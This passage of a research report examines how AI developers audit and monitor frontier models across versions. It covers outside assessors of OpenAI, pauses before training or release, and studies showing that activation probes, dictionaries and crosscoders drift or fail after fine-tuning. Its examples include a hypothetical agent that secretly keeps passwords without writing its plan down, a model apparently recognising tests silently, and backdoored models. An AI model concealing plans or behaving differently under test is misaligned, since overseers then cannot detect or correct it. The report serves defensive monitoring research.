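Developers can also make a training run wait for a check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

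Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations now assessing OpenAI's safety work, is examining four claims that could outline such a case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims: training did not reward models for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the password-keeping agent, the evidence that training was sound would come from the tasks and the grader. Auditors could test the agent on staged drives containing password files and search the logs of its internal use. They would need to read activations mainly to support the claim about detection, because the agent's plan never appears in its text.

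A new version does not always require all this evidence again. Quantisation leaves the training record unchanged, so engineers would mainly have to recheck the probe's threshold, but further reinforcement learning could undermine all four claims.

OpenAI's guidelines also ask developers to track whether a model recognises tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer that looked only at what the model wrote would probably set such a threshold too leniently, since Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have recognised some tests without saying so. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them fully and still have no check that could block internal use or public release.

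### How long reviews last

The Decoder noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike a good balance. Some delays in 2026 have been much longer.

Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve security and alignment. For the first 14 days after training a frontier model, the company also won't use it for research on making models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter sceptical of the company's motives, Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before such use, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June.

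| Delay or review | Length | Share of a 56-day release interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt after the September breach | 11 days | 20% |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 25% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | 25% |
| Deep audit of a 9-billion-parameter model by ten people (estimate) | 24 days | 43% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 75% |
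| The wait before capabilities research that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | 107% to 161% |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 4 months | About 220% |
| Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI | 4 months | About 220% |

Engineers spent much of the pauses on security and monitoring, so the pauses are weak evidence of how long an audit takes. They do show that developers will accept delays about as long as a deep audit would require. In Anthropic's 14-day wait, auditors could probably refit probes and train a natural language autoencoder, but they would not have time to trace a hundred prompts.

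Apollo's assessment is too slow to be a condition for releasing a single version. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI would usually release two flagship models in that time. But Apollo is also studying training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Its findings about the training process could apply to later models, as long as OpenAI keeps the same methods. Amodei likewise wants evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models.

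Among the other assessors, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Outside assessors can confirm only what a company lets them see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

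### What the law requires when a version changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report may come out at the same time as the model, so the act does not make a release wait.

In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the EU rules, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At its usual pace, OpenAI would release three flagship models between scheduled reviews.

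A change in capabilities is also a poor signal that a monitor needs retesting. A light fine-tune could introduce bad behavior in the agent, or make a frozen probe unreliable, without making the model more capable, so it might not require a new report. Engineers therefore need their own rule for retesting probes and dictionaries when the weights change.

Amodei's proposed law would intervene earlier. It would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

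### Competitors and the cost of delay

If only one developer waits, it may lose ground to the others. Amodei says that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a 24-day audit uses up about a quarter of its lead and a six-week delay nearly half. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos. Customers also miss out on better models. They never got to use GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

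How much an audit slows a company also depends on what has to wait. If an audit delays only the public release, and takes less time than the interval between models, the company falls behind by the length of one audit and then keeps its usual pace. If staff can't use a new model to help build the next, the delay can recur with every generation. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore slow development much more than an equally long wait before public release.

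Companies have already loosened commitments of this kind. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it weakened that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (AI News, 2025).

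Common rules would reduce the penalty for waiting. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and it wants shared standards so that careful developers are not at a disadvantage (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). But the US government has so far refused to slow AI development. Rules in democratic countries also would not bind China, whose models Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first (Amodei).

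Critics also doubt that companies should set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date and that the company's products kept appearing on time. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders can see that a release is late, but they need access to the company to learn whether anyone used the time for an audit.

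### Models in use before their release

A requirement to audit a model before public release doesn't cover the weeks or months when the company's own staff are using it. OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them. Its employees can give such models access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure.

Some faults appear only during internal use. In July, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before allowing limited use again. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. A developer with strict checks before internal use would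 still need to run monitors afterwards.

Keeping the most capable models inside the company would not solve the problem. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed doing this, but Anthropic says it would not remove the risk (Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026)). It would also leave auditors without a release date to work towards.

A developer could require the audit earlier, so that no one used a checkpoint until auditors had cleared it. If staff switched to a new checkpoint every week, a 24-day audit of each would require four teams, and everyone would be working with a model more than three weeks old. Automated conversation tests and refitted probes would be ready well within the week, and engineers could use an old probe immediately if it still worked on the new weights.

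## Whether a probe still works after the model is retrained

Engineers can try an old probe on a new version within minutes of receiving the weights, but they can't tell from its scores alone whether it still works. Experiments from 2026 suggest that when developers retrain a model without replacing the base model, the activations usually keep the information the probe needs. But the probe's scores often shift, so a threshold chosen for the old version can produce many times more alarms on the new one, or almost none.

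### How retraining changes the scores

If retraining changes an activation from h to h′, the score of a linear probe, w·h + b, changes by w·(h′ − h). Only the part of the activation's change that lies along w affects the score, however large the rest is.

Retraining can shift all the probe's scores by about the same amount, or spread them out or bunch them together. It can also rotate the direction that separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The vector w then no longer points along that direction, so the probe's scores differ less between harmful and harmless cases.

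AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it changes under a rotation but not under a uniform shift or rescaling. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful responses are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 2 respectively. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless responses. If retraining raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags 9.2% of them, but the AUC stays at 0.92.

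If d is the gap between the two means in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

A rotation by an angle θ reduces d to d cos θ if both groups spread equally in every direction. The table shows the results for the example.

| Change after retraining | AUC | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
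| Every score rises by one standard deviation | 0.92 | 9.2% | 75% |
| Every score falls by one standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| Every score doubles | 0.92 | 12% | 80% |
| The separating direction rotates by 30° | 0.89 | 1.0% | 28% |

Engineers would probably notice nine times the usual number of alarms on release day. A fall in the probe's scores is more dangerous, because engineers could mistake the missing alarms for better behaviour by the model.

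If retraining raises a probe's scores, the false-positive rate grows by the largest factor at strict thresholds. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by five, a 1% rate by nine and a 0.05% rate by 22. In a cascade where the probe normally passes 2% of prompts to a language model, the same rise increases that share to about 15%, and the second stage costs seven times as much to run.

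### Large drops in AUC after fine-tuning

The broadest test of frozen probes so far, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), found that model updates often degraded them. Duan trained linear probes on two small open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some probes detected harmful requests, some personal information and some high-stakes situations. Others distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Duan then updated the models in up to 12 ways and measured each unchanged probe's AUC on the new activations.

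Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe type, update, layer and training sample, using six layers and five training samples for each probe. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
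| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, learns a small correction to a weight matrix. Engineers can apply the correction while the model runs or merge it into the weights beforehand. Both did the same damage, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how it is applied. QLoRA, which combines LoRA with 4-bit quantisation, did the most damage, although the quantisation alone did very little.

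The probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of their cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan suggests that details such as names and numbers may lie along directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning displaces them easily. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these probes because they were the least accurate before any update, with a median AUC of 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information.

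Fine-tuning preserved most of the information but moved the signal away from the direction the old probe used. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 cells.

The 2,520 cells are far from independent because they come from 21 updated versions of two models. Merging a correction hardly changes the result, so the main fine-tuning figures are based on eight training runs. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, but another set of fine-tunes could easily give a figure well above or below 43%.

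In Duan's main tests, every probe read the last token of the prompt. In a smaller test with 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. A probe for the password-keeping agent would have to read the agent's own tokens, so the main results may understate how fast that probe would go out of date.

### Steady AUC with a drifting threshold

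Other probes have kept nearly the same AUC after much heavier retraining. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. Distillation here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

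The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompts similar to the training set, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a set of prompts from another source. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the size of the rotation and the change in AUC.

The rotation formula predicted that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the groups in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't measure. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most rotated about as much under distillation. Engineers who measured only the angle would therefore learn little about whether a probe still worked.

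The probes' thresholds were less stable than their AUCs. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. The same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this kind of drift directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes for harmful requests on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, chose the best layer, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version and changed nothing else. They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by about 95% in another. The table gives some of the results.

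| Update | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 8B base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, 7B chat models | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
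| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of training | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts. At a company that receives a million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000 a day. In the sixth row, the probe missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts after the update, up from a quarter. All 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria, since none had a large drop in AUC or an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

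A shift and a rescaling of the scores explain most of the change in how many harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores of these prompts to the new mean and standard deviation, then calculated how many would cross. Their estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90% of 63 tests. When they adjusted only the mean, it was that close in 73%.

The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and on a set of safety examples. The false-positive rate ended up much further from its target after the safety training. At the worst layer, it reached 21 times the target after only 25 training steps, compared with 1.6 times for Alpaca. They think that safety training may move harmless prompts towards the side the probe reads as harmful. If so, a developer that trains a model to be safer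 can flood its own reviewers with false alarms. More training didn't increase the damage, so engineers can't assume that a short fine-tune is harmless. (Shire and Kim did only one training run for each combination of data and length.)

The prompt format may cause part of the drift. In the first nine tests, Shire and Kim gave chat models plain text without the markers that normally surround a user's message, and eight of those tests showed at least a doubling. In the other nine, they gave chat models the usual format, and only two tests showed at least a doubling. In both of those, the update changed the format as well as the weights. Engineers should therefore test a probe on prompts in the exact format the new version will receive.

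### Why the results differ

Tsatsos and Shire and Kim agree with each other. A shift in the scores can push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold without changing AUC, and both studies found signs of this. It is harder to explain why Duan found large drops in AUC where these two studies found almost none.

The choice of layer probably accounts for part of the difference. Duan counted results from all six layers, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, chose the layer that worked best on the old model. In Shire and Kim's 18 tests of public updates, the AUC at the chosen layer changed by at most 0.006. At other layers it fell by up to 0.106, and by up to 0.157 when they constrained the size of w less strictly. An engineer would normally deploy a probe only at the best layer, so Duan's 43% probably overstates the share of deployed probes that would fail.

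Duan also read a single token, whereas Tsatsos averaged activations over eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged them over a whole prompt or user message. An average is likely to be steadier. When Shire and Kim read only the last position in some of their tests, one probe's AUC fell by 0.048, slightly less than what Duan counts as a large drop. They also chose the layer again for that test, so the change of position may not be the only cause.

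These differences may not explain everything. Shire and Kim's LoRA fine-tunes lowered the AUC by a median of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap. Like Duan, Bakker and Louizos, whose work Shire and Kim cite, found larger drops, averaging 0.05 to 0.10 after they fine-tuned two Qwen models on a few hundred examples of refusals.

Whether a probe still works after fine-tuning also seems to depend on what the model is taught. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them four of the hidden behaviours from AuditBench, the collection of flawed models that Anthropic used to test auditing agents. The documents mentioned made-up companies and people as if they were real. The researchers had fitted probes on the original Qwen3-14B to recognise true statements.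 These probes told real things from fictional ones with an AUC of 0.84 on the original model and between 0.65 and 0.83 on the fine-tuned versions, depending on the training method and stage. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC fell only from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.83.

The worst results for Qwen came from training directly on the chat model, which made it believe in many things that the documents never mentioned. This update changed the property the probe was meant to read, much as Duan's privacy training did. Not all training has this effect, since Duan's safety training hardly affected the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

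Shire and Kim describe two anonymous papers, both under review, that followed probes through successive stages of training. *The Base Case* tested probes on versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for 5% false positives. The scores kept their order across versions, but the threshold needed for that false positive rate changed. It changed less when the updated model had already been through post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) than when it was a base model. *Fighting the Drift* compared frozen probes with newly fitted ones on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen and new probes appeared after the first stage of fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

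These findings are encouraging for companies that release several versions of one base model, because each release starts from a model that has already been through that first stage. In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo 2 and a version of Llama 3.1, the final stage of training, which is reinforcement learning in both families, changed the false-positive rate by no more than about 10%. Tsatsos left models trained only by reinforcement learning out of his main study because their activations had barely changed. The cosine similarity between old and new activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation.

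### Repairs in order of cost

Engineers can check whether a probe needs repair by running stored harmless prompts through the retrained model and counting the probe's alarms. In 156 of Shire and Kim's tests at different layers, this count identified 94% of the probes whose false-positive rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria identified only 2% of the probes whose rate had changed that much. Engineers can run stored harmful prompts in the same way to check whether the probe still catches them.

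Duan instead trained a program to predict which probes would fail, using only facts known before testing the new version. When engineers can test 30% of the probes, they find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures by using the program's ranking than by using a simpler ranking based on past averages. This saves little work for probes on prompts, because one pass through the model supplies activations for every probe. It could be more useful for agents, where each test requires running whole tasks again.

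The times below are estimates for a model with 70 billion parameters. They assume prompts of 200 tokens, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, and ten minutes for a person to label a transcript.

| Repair | Data needed | New labels | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | None | About a minute |
| Realign the activations | Activations from both versions on the same prompts | None | A few minutes |
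| Refit the probe | The original labelled prompts, perhaps 4,000 | None | About five minutes, plus the fitting |
| Relabel | New transcripts from the new version | Hundreds | 50 hours of reading for 300 transcripts |

Engineers reset the threshold by scoring the stored harmless prompts with the new version and choosing the value that flags 1% of them. In all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold can't restore accuracy that the probe has lost. The Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic, and *The Base Case* found that prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Anyone who can alter the update or the stored prompts can deliberately defeat such checks,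 so a company has to restrict access to both.

Realignment translates the new model's activations back into the old model's. Engineers run the same prompts through both versions and fit a matrix A so that Ah′ is as close as possible to h, where h′ is the new activation and h is the old one. The frozen probe then reads Ah′. Engineers don't need to know which prompts are harmful, and one matrix serves every probe at that layer. They can save the old model's activations instead of keeping it running, since the activations for 1,000 prompts, averaged over each prompt, take up only about 16 megabytes per layer.

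Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, of which 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, a lenient standard. The two types of probe that needed the most repairs did much better than this standard required. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and probes for harmful requests ended slightly above their original AUC. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement came from the real relation between the two versions.

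Duan judged these repairs by AUC, which doesn't show whether the old threshold is valid again. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they fitted A by ridge regression, which penalises large entries, and in 13 of the 27 when they restricted A to rotations and reflections. Engineers who realign a probe therefore have to reset its threshold too. *Fighting the Drift* also found that realigned probes were sometimes less accurate than unchanged ones.

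Refitting the probe and choosing a new threshold avoids these problems, if engineers still have the labelled prompts. In Tsatsos's experiments, probes fitted on the successor had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old probes had on the same model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a newly fitted probe did about as well as one on the original model, even after training intended to make the model less harmful or more honest. The harmfulness probes in that study needed 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions, which the researchers reused for each refit.

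Refitting a probe takes only a few minutes longer than realigning it, so a company with its own labelled prompts has little reason to realign. Realignment is more useful to an outside auditor who receives a probe without its training data, or to a company that had to delete the data for privacy reasons.

Engineers need to label new examples when the old ones no longer represent what the probe should find. A request for help with a biological weapon keeps its label whichever model reads it, but a transcript of an old version hiding a password may not represent the new version, which may conceal things differently or in other situations. Engineers would have to run the new agent on fresh tasks and have people label the results. People can't label a plan that never appears in the text, so some of the examples would have to come from models with planted flaws.

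### New base models and frontier scale

None of the three main studies tested a frontier model, and the largest model in any of them had 32 billion parameters. In a separate study, Nutter and colleagues tested probes on a model with 70 billion. The probes lost less accuracy on it than on the smaller model in that study, but the two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

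The good results with reinforcement learning may not carry over to frontier models either. The open models in these experiments had probably received far less of it than a current frontier model, and a longer run could change the activations more. This matters because successive releases built on the same base model may differ mainly by further reinforcement learning.

The studies also left out new base models. Shire and Kim excluded the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the activations have different lengths. They didn't try a rectangular matrix, which could in principle translate between vectors of different lengths. Tsatsos cites an earlier Anthropic study of models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Directions that revealed the misbehaviour worked across models with the same base and different hidden goals, but not across models with different bases.

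However, a new name doesn't always mean a new base model. Shire and Kim's probe for Qwen2 worked almost unchanged on Qwen2.5, which would be very surprising if the developer had started again from random weights. Outsiders with access to a model's activations could use a frozen probe as a rough test. If its AUC falls to about 0.5, no better than guessing, that suggests the base model is new.

For a new base, engineers would go straight to refitting, and they would have to choose the layer again. The labelled prompts remain valid, so a probe for dangerous requests could still be ready within a day. (Dictionaries take much longer to replace, and even an ordinary fine-tune changes when their features are active, as Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, in *Feature Drift*, argue.)

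### Monitors that read text

A separate classifier that reads users' prompts needs none of these repairs. It gives a prompt the same score whichever version of the model answers it, so its threshold stays valid even when the developer changes the base model. But it requires more computation on every prompt, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe adds virtually none.

Classifiers that read the model's answers carry over less well to a new version, which may write longer answers or include more code. This could shift the classifier's scores, much as retraining shifts a probe's. Engineers would have to generate new answers to the stored harmless prompts and check the classifier's false-positive rate on those answers.

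Text monitors can also become less accurate when the traffic changes. Tsatsos compared his probes with a simple text classifier based on short sequences of letters. On prompts like those in the training data, the classifier's AUC was 0.73 and the probes' were 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.64 and the probes' to between 0.67 and 0.84. A language model would do much better than this classifier, but it too has to handle requests unlike those its developers tested.

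The main weakness of text monitors is that they can check only what the model writes. Before the password-keeping agent acts, they could detect its plan only if the plan appears in its written reasoning. A later version could form the same plan without writing it down, just as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have recognised tests without writing that it had. The text monitor would still run unchanged, and its false-positive rate could stay on target while it missed every case.

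## Whether dictionaries and circuit analyses carry over to the next version

Engineers can refit a probe in minutes, but a team that has labelled a dictionary and traced a hundred prompts may lose weeks of work when the weights change. How much of that work survives largely decides whether deep audits are affordable. Let F be the cost of a full study of one version, u the cost of updating the study for the next version, and k the number of versions built on one base model. The average cost per version is

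u + (F − u) / k

If nothing carries over, u equals F and the company pays the full cost every time. If almost everything does, u is close to zero and the average cost falls to about F/k. Experiments so far, mostly on open models with at most 20 billion parameters, suggest that a dictionary's features remain usable after fine-tuning, but that their labels are less reliable, especially for behaviour that safety training has changed.

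### Old dictionaries on new versions

A common way to test a dictionary is to replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. Tsatsos reports the results of such a test by Kissane and colleagues in 2024. On Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. But on Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

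Galichin and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained dictionaries on the base models and applied them unchanged to the chat models, which raised the reconstruction error by 7% to 8%. About 5% came from switching from ordinary text to conversations, and only 2% to 3% from switching models. The error barely rose for the Qwen dictionaries, which the researchers attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. A company could probably avoid much of the added error by including conversations and agent transcripts in the first dictionary's training data.

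### Labels that no longer fit

A feature's label can become wrong even if the dictionary still reconstructs activations well. Comparing the reconstruction ĥ = Df + d with the activation h tests whether the features add up to h, whereas a label such as "withholding information" describes the text on which one feature is active. Suppose fine-tuning leads the model to use that feature's direction whenever it gives a short answer. The reconstruction could still match h exactly, but an investigator who saw the feature active on "Done: 412 duplicates removed" would wrongly conclude that the model was withholding information.

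Galichin and colleagues call this kind of change feature drift. To measure it, they ran the same text through the base and chat models and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens where the activations differed most. On these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Their dictionaries allow 100 active features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The overlap on other tokens was presumably higher.

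Their test of refusals shows why this matters for an audit. For the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list into a direction and removed it from the chat model's activations as it answered harmful requests. With the chat model's list, the share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, but with the base model's list it fell only to about 70%. An auditor who kept watching the base model's features would have missed most of those that controlled refusal. (Turning a base model into a chat model is probably a bigger change than most later updates, so the lists for two successive releases may overlap more.)

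### Feature damage from quantisation

Engineers can find suspect labels without reading any passages. They run the same text through both versions of the model, apply the old dictionary to each, and compute the correlation between each feature's old and new activity. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B with one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries and counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9. The table compares survival with the change in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

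| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At seven bits the model predicted text better than before, although nearly a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. An engineer who checked only perplexity would have thought the old dictionary was still safe to use. At six bits the features were degraded but not lost, since no feature's correlation fell below 0.5, but at four bits more than half did.

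These results look much worse than those in Duan's study of frozen probes, where even 4-bit quantisation did little harm. One reason may be that the feature study simulated the simplest rounding method, while the probe study included methods designed to limit the damage. Signal strength probably matters too. At six bits, 92% of the features with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5% of those with the lowest, and a probe for harmful requests presumably reads a fairly strong signal. Auditors can use peak activity to choose features that are likely to survive. A formula based only on statistics from the original model predicted survival at six bits with an AUC of 0.97.

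Duan counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand, which left out over half of the dictionary. A feature that represents a rare plan to keep passwords would be left out too. An investigator who relies on several features at once may also have more trouble than the table suggests. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) proposes, without testing it, that combinations of blurred features fail before single features do. If ten features were each readable 90% of the time, independently, all ten would be readable at once only 35% of the time.

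### One dictionary for two versions

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions so that auditors can concentrate on what changed. A common tool for this is the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both versions at once. Each feature j has one activity f_j for a given token but two vectors, d_j for the old version and d′_j for the new one. With constants b and b′, the reconstructions are

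ĥ = Σ f_j d_j + b

ĥ′ = Σ f_j d′_j + b′

and training in the original design minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j‖ + ‖d′_j‖)

The last term keeps most features inactive. If training shrinks d_j to zero, the old version does not seem to use feature j, so auditors treat the feature as new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features only look new, for two reasons. First, if a feature is strong in the new version but weak in the old one, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking d_j to zero, even though the old version uses the feature a little. Second, the total penalty is the same for one shared feature with activity a, which adds a(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), as for two separate features, which add a‖d‖ and a‖d′‖. Training can therefore split a shared concept into one feature that looks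 old and another that looks new.

To fix both problems, they dropped the penalty and used a method called BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features to an average of 100 per token. Nothing now pushes d_j towards zero, and a split concept uses up two of the 100 places. They also measured how well each apparently new feature explained the old version's activations, by finding the β that minimises

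Σ ‖β f_j d′_j − h‖²

over many tokens. Dividing this β by the corresponding value for the new version gives a ratio near zero for a truly new feature and near one for a feature both versions use equally. The table counts a feature as falsely new if the ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Update | New features, original loss | Falsely new | New features, BatchTopK | Falsely new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base to chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
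| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base to chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | |

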